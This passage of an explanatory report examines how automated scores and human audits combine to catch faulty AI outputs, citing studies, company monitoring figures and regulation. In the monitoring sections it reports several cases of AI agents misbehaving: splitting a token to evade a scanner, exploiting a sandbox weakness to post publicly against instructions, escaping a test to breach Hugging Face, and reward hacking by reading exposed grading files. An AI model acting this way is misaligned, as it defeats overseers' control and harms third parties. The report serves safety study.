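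A score that imitates people may share their blind spots. Wen and colleagues compared the students' verdicts on programs with two automatic checks. The verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the two easiest tests and 0.49 with the full test suite, which defined correctness. They matched the cruder check more closely, probably because the students also relied on simple tests. If a company used such a check as its score and such people as its auditors, a program that failed only on unusual inputs could easily pass both.

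#### Why different mistakes are hard to use

When people and models make different mistakes, someone still has to know which answer to trust. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions. Choosing between their answers by stated confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

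Combining the two sources had more room to improve accuracy in Shi and colleagues' study, where people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions. They tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, calibration method and type of help. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the better source alone. Jain and colleagues did better with a similar rule, probably because their fact-checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy.

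Looking for faults is easier for an overseer than choosing one final answer. The company can recheck every transcript that either the score or the expert flags as faulty, without deciding in advance which to trust, although this produces more false alarms.

### Experts who judge only what lies in their field

Some outputs are too broad for any one expert to judge fully. A cardiologist may be unable to say which disease a patient has, but can confidently say that it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial judgements.

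Their method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options, each belonging to a different specialist:

1. Pick a question and choose one of the K specialists at random.
2. Ask the specialist only whether the answer is the option in their field.
3. If the specialist says yes, the right answer is known. If the specialist says no, record that option as wrong, which is called a complementary label.
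4. Compare the model's answer with the label.

Suppose the specialist has ruled out an option. If the model's answer is right, it can't be the excluded option. If it is wrong, it is the excluded option with probability 1/(K − 1), because the specialist was chosen at random and each wrong option was equally likely to come up. The model therefore picks an excluded option at a rate of (1 − A)/(K − 1), where A is its accuracy. If q is the share of questions on which it avoids the excluded option, solving for A gives

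$$\hat A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

For example, suppose specialists exclude one option in each of 600 four-option questions, and the model chooses the excluded option 60 times. Then q is 0.9, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Nobody had to know the right answer to any question. Reporting the 90% as the model's accuracy would have been 20 percentage points higher than this estimate.

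The price is a larger random error, because each "no" carries less information than a full answer. To reach the same precision, an overseer needs

$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

times as many complementary labels as full answers. At an accuracy of 70%, this is 3.9 times as many with four options and 12.4 times as many with ten.

The procedure also produces some full answers, because a randomly chosen specialist says yes to one in K questions. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. With 1,000 four-option questions and a true accuracy of 70%, about 250 questions would get a full answer and 750 an exclusion, which together would be about as informative as 444 full answers. This makes the procedure worthwhile if nobody could otherwise have supplied the full answers.

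Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama report that the estimates worked on widely used benchmarks and on medical and financial questions. They also used the estimates in place of measured accuracy to design AI agents automatically, and the resulting agents performed better. The same method would let a developer improve a system on questions that no single expert can answer.

The specialists still have to be right about their own fields. If each rejected the correct option one time in ten, the estimate from the exclusions would be about 64% instead of 70%. The options must also divide neatly between specialists, which a list of diseases may do but a coding transcript doesn't.

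Splitting an open-ended task into parts can leave out the main question. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break questions into parts and pass the parts it was unsure of to people. This helped with some factual questions, but none of the final answers to 17 test questions about deception was right. The model had divided up the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, and no one was asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

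The company could still borrow the idea by sending each transcript to one of four specialists, chosen at random, and multiplying the number of faults they find by four. If every fault lay in exactly one specialist's field, the estimate would be right on average, but it would take four times as many audits to match the precision of experts who could judge everything. All four specialists would miss a fault that can only be recognized with knowledge of more than one field, such as a database change that is harmless until another part of the program relies on it.

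## What has happened where scores and audits are used together?

Several organisations that combine automated scores with audits have published results. They mostly report what their checks caught, and rarely how many bad outputs got past both the score and the auditors. Most of the figures for companies are also self-reported.

### Automatic review of code at OpenAI

By November 2025, a model was reviewing every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) explains that the model works best when it can read the whole repository, not only the proposed change. The model comments on likely bugs, and the developer audits each comment by deciding whether to act on it.

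A model told to list every possible issue finds more real bugs but raises more false alarms. Trębacz's team therefore wants the benefit of each comment to exceed its cost. Let P be the probability that a comment is right, B the cost of the bug it would prevent, C the cost of checking the comment and W the cost of a wrong comment. The comment is worth making if

$$P B > C + (1-P)\,W.$$

Suppose checking a comment takes half an hour and a wrong one wastes two more hours. If the bug would take up ten hours later, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would take up only one hour, the chance has to be at least 83%.

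More than 80% of developers' reactions to the comments were positive. This figure doesn't reflect the bugs that the model missed, and it is only a rough measure of the flags' precision because developers can misjudge a comment. Trębacz several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right. The experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate comments also found it hard to judge them on code they didn't maintain.

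OpenAI tracks how often problems get past the review. Trębacz said that this was not a prominent problem so far, but gave no figure. She also reported that people had begun to rely on the review and might take the model's approval to mean that code was safe to deploy. Approval is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model, Codex, both writes and reviews code. If it writes code based on a wrong interpretation of what the program should do, it may repeat that error in its review.

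### Monitoring agents that work for hours

A reviewer who looks only at single code changes can't see what an agent is working towards over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem during internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. In one case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an access token, a kind of password, to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. The model openly wrote that it did this to get around the scanner.

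In another case, the user told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. But the benchmark's instructions called for a public pull request, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly.

OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the model's whole sequence of actions. The monitor can stop a session and alert the user, who reviews the session and decides whether the model may continue. The user knows best what the model had permission to do, but also wants the task finished. Anthropic had already found that users who must approve every action stop paying attention to what they approve.

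OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but OpenAI gave no detection rate. It rated all the missed actions as low severity. In one, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. An auditor who rated the action by what it could have done might consider it more severe.

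The test also used only failures that OpenAI had already noticed. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access, but that report also depends on what the monitor and the users can detect.

### Coverage after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and reached a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, it acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal use of its most capable models and on their largest training runs, and had not covered every run with tools. Such gaps lower the overall detection rate. A monitor that catches 80% of the faults in the runs it covers catches only 40% of all faults if half of them occur in runs it doesn't cover.

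In August, OpenAI extended the monitoring, requiring it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools and most other internal and external settings.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* adds detail on the series of automated checks that OpenAI described in August. After probes check the model's internal activity, a reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent can write and run code to examine the evidence.

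OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. This sample can be used to estimate how many faults the probes miss, but the estimate includes only the kinds of fault that the reviewer recognises. If the company in the example did this, it would send about 4,700 of its 94,250 unflagged transcripts, of which about 10 would be faulty. If the reviewer recognised all 10, the company would correctly estimate 200 missed faults, since each one found represents 20. If the reviewer recognised only half of them, the estimate would be 100, and if it missed all the same faults as the probes, the estimate would be zero.

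It doesn't measure what the reviewer itself misses. This matters most for OpenAI's frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic, which skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. Measuring the reviewer's misses there would require auditing activity it had passed, preferably using people or a very different model.

OpenAI's evidence that the new system works comes from two incidents. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI tested the system on a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. It would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew about that attack when it expanded the system.

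The second incident was a new one in September, when a model found a way to the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. This is better evidence that alerts reach people quickly and that people act on them, but one success can't establish a detection rate.

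### What a thousand alerts reveal

OpenAI has published alert counts from a monitor that checks its internal coding agents. According to AINews, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, the full records of the agents' work, in about five months. Around 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert and went to people for review. Many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system. No conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level.

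That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 trajectories, while the company in the example flags 575 per 10,000. A low alert rate keeps human review manageable, but it could mean that the agents rarely misbehave, that the threshold is very strict or that the monitor misses a lot of misbehavior. Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of public coding sessions, but it used different agents and a different definition, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

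Random human audits could distinguish these explanations only if the missed faults were fairly common. Suppose there were ten million trajectories, and OpenAI wanted to be 95% confident that the monitor had missed fewer than 1,000 bad ones. By the rule of three, expert auditors would have to read 30,000 random unflagged trajectories and find no faults. At 1,000 audits a month, that would take two and a half years. But 300 audits without a fault would be enough to rule out a miss rate as high as Transluce's 1.9%.

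Anthropic has released a more informative figure. Claude Code's two-stage automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases of overstepping. The figure covers only known cases and only the automated check, so it isn't the miss rate of a process that includes human auditors. Google DeepMind's fact-checking study measured people and a model together, but in an experiment with recruited raters, not in the company's own monitoring.

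### Can monitors still read the model's reasoning?

Much of this monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommends investing in such monitoring but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may become less effective.

OpenAI tests its models' monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves the plan out. OpenAI has added results for several models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, to their system cards, and has released test data and code so that other developers can report the same measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, urges developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on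 Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to publish such results once standard tests exist.

These tests make models easier to compare, but a high monitorability score doesn't guarantee a high detection rate in use. The monitor may not check every run, or the people who receive its alerts may dismiss a valid one.

Training can also unintentionally make a model harder to monitor. OpenAI found that it had accidentally let reward graders see the chain of thought during some reinforcement learning for recent models. This could have taught the models to write reasoning that looks good, as in the earlier experiment where agents learned to hide their intent. OpenAI analysed the consequences and concluded that the evidence did not point to damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis.

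### Checks by outsiders and dissenters

Redwood's review is an outside check on an argument that OpenAI wrote. METR examined the events more closely in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigation covered how the agents behaved and worked together, so it complements OpenAI's monitoring figures but doesn't verify them.

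A monitor that read each agent's transcript separately might have missed much of this coordination. An auditor who read only one transcript would have the same difficulty, because the other half of an exchange is in another agent's record.

OpenAI has since proposed a kind of internal audit as well. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to become a safety case, the evidence-based argument about risk that industries such as aviation use.

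*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, is the fullest account of OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines. When someone makes the case for a training run, a colleague in a different role writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the case's claims. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

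The automatic pause removes one common failure, in which an alert is correct but nobody reads it. But the guidelines call for high recall on known kinds of misbehaviour, and a developer can only measure recall on faults it knows about.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend that both agents and people review training datasets, and that automated graders never see a model's chain of thought. The guidelines also recommend storing transcripts in a form nobody can alter, so that later investigators can trust the record. They do not cover the use of finished models.

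### An audit of 4,352 trajectories

Research teams often describe their audits in more detail than companies describe their monitoring. The Accio Team's *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) introduces Occamy-1.0, a model for office work with tools and files, and reports a search for reward hacking in three stages:

1. Fixed rules look for signs such as tampering with the grader, or an unusually high reward for very little work.
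2. A reviewer reads every trajectory in the context of its task, and a second reviewer independently checks every suspected case.
3. The team compares the most serious verdicts with the raw record of tool calls and the grader's evidence.

The team confirmed a case only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. It left cases with missing evidence marked as unknown, for people to review. The report doesn't specify whether people or models carried out the second stage.

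The latest audit covered 4,352 trajectories and confirmed four cases, about one in 1,100. Its second stage included trajectories that the rules had passed, so it could find errors the rules had missed. But four is a minimum, because the audit used a strict standard of proof.

All four cases of reward hacking came from repeated runs of the same task. The Accio Team takes this as a sign that the reward hacking came mainly from defective tasks and graders rather than from a deceptive strategy in the model. That is plausible for a model of this size, but four cases from one task are little more evidence than a single case.

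The defects the team found may be more useful to other developers than the rate. Some agents found the reference answers in public repositories, and others found grading files that the system had exposed too early. Some tasks required tools that didn't work, and the grader rewarded plausible made-up answers. In one kind of task, the agent could pass only by bypassing a broken tool and reading the database behind it. Developers often choose training tasks by a model's pass rate, so such a task could look suitable and then teach the model to repeat the exploit. The team therefore audits the trajectories used to select tasks as well as those produced in training.

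### An audit one step removed from the score

An audit sometimes checks the labels used to build a score rather than the score itself. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the internal activity of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to decide whether answers met the criteria in a rubric. GPT-4o supplied the labels. The researchers checked the labels by hand on 100 answers, which involved 600 decisions. Weighted by importance, their agreement with GPT-4o was 90.9%. Most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as clarity and completeness.

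The small judge agreed with GPT-4o on 87.5% of the weighted decisions in the same benchmark. If that rate and GPT-4o's rate of agreement with people hold for the same decisions, the judge's agreement with people could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. It would be about 78% if the judge disagreed with GPT-4o only where GPT-4o was right, and about 97% if the judge corrected all of GPT-4o's mistakes. If the judge's disagreements with GPT-4o were independent of GPT-4o's mistakes, it would be about 81%.

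Xie and colleagues then used a small judge of this kind as a reward for training on science questions. The policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 when the reward came from a larger judge that took almost 11 times as much computing time. The human audit had covered a fixed set of answers to general prompts, not these science questions, so it can't show whether the judge remained accurate while the policy was being trained on its scores.

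### A hybrid framework with doubtful measurements

Ayankoya, Kuyoro and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Human Oversight for Aligned Large Language Models*, combine automated scoring and human review in one system. A reward model scores outputs, automated tests and adversarial prompts check for failures, and people label the uncertain or high-risk cases. People also label the failures found in the tests, and these labels update the reward model. The system scored 89.3 on a composite measure of following human intent, compared with 82.6 for ordinary RLHF.

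The loop is sensible, but the results are weak evidence for it:

- Two of the datasets used to test the system also supplied training data for the reward model and for the classifiers that graded its outputs. A model could score well by matching the graders' quirks.
- The researchers stopped training the reward model according to the same composite score that they later used to compare the systems.
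- In one table, the column for the composite score repeats the figures for "oversight efficiency", a different measure.
- The reported failure rate on adversarial prompts, 24.6%, is the sum of four categories, so it counts an answer twice if it fails in two ways. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the system behaved well in 94.2% of such tests, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure.

If people review only the cases where the automated score is uncertain, they also miss those where it is confident but wrong. Ayankoya and colleagues acknowledge that their automated audits can find only the problems that their adversarial prompts and classifiers cover. Having people check a random sample of outputs would have addressed both limitations.

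### What official texts ask for

Once it applies, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The article doesn't set a minimum detection rate for this oversight or require audits of outputs that looked safe.

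In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, examined why human oversight of automated decisions fails in practice. The paper, which offers no legal interpretation, distinguishes oversight that exists only formally from oversight that improves decisions. If operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it. The EDPS therefore recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's suggestions treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

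In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the rating. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so it could not have corrected any errors it found.

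The EDPS also recommends showing operators a system's confidence and the reasons for its output. But in the experiments on fact-checking, people who saw the AI's verdict with its confidence did worse when the AI was wrong, so an organisation that follows this advice could weaken its audits.
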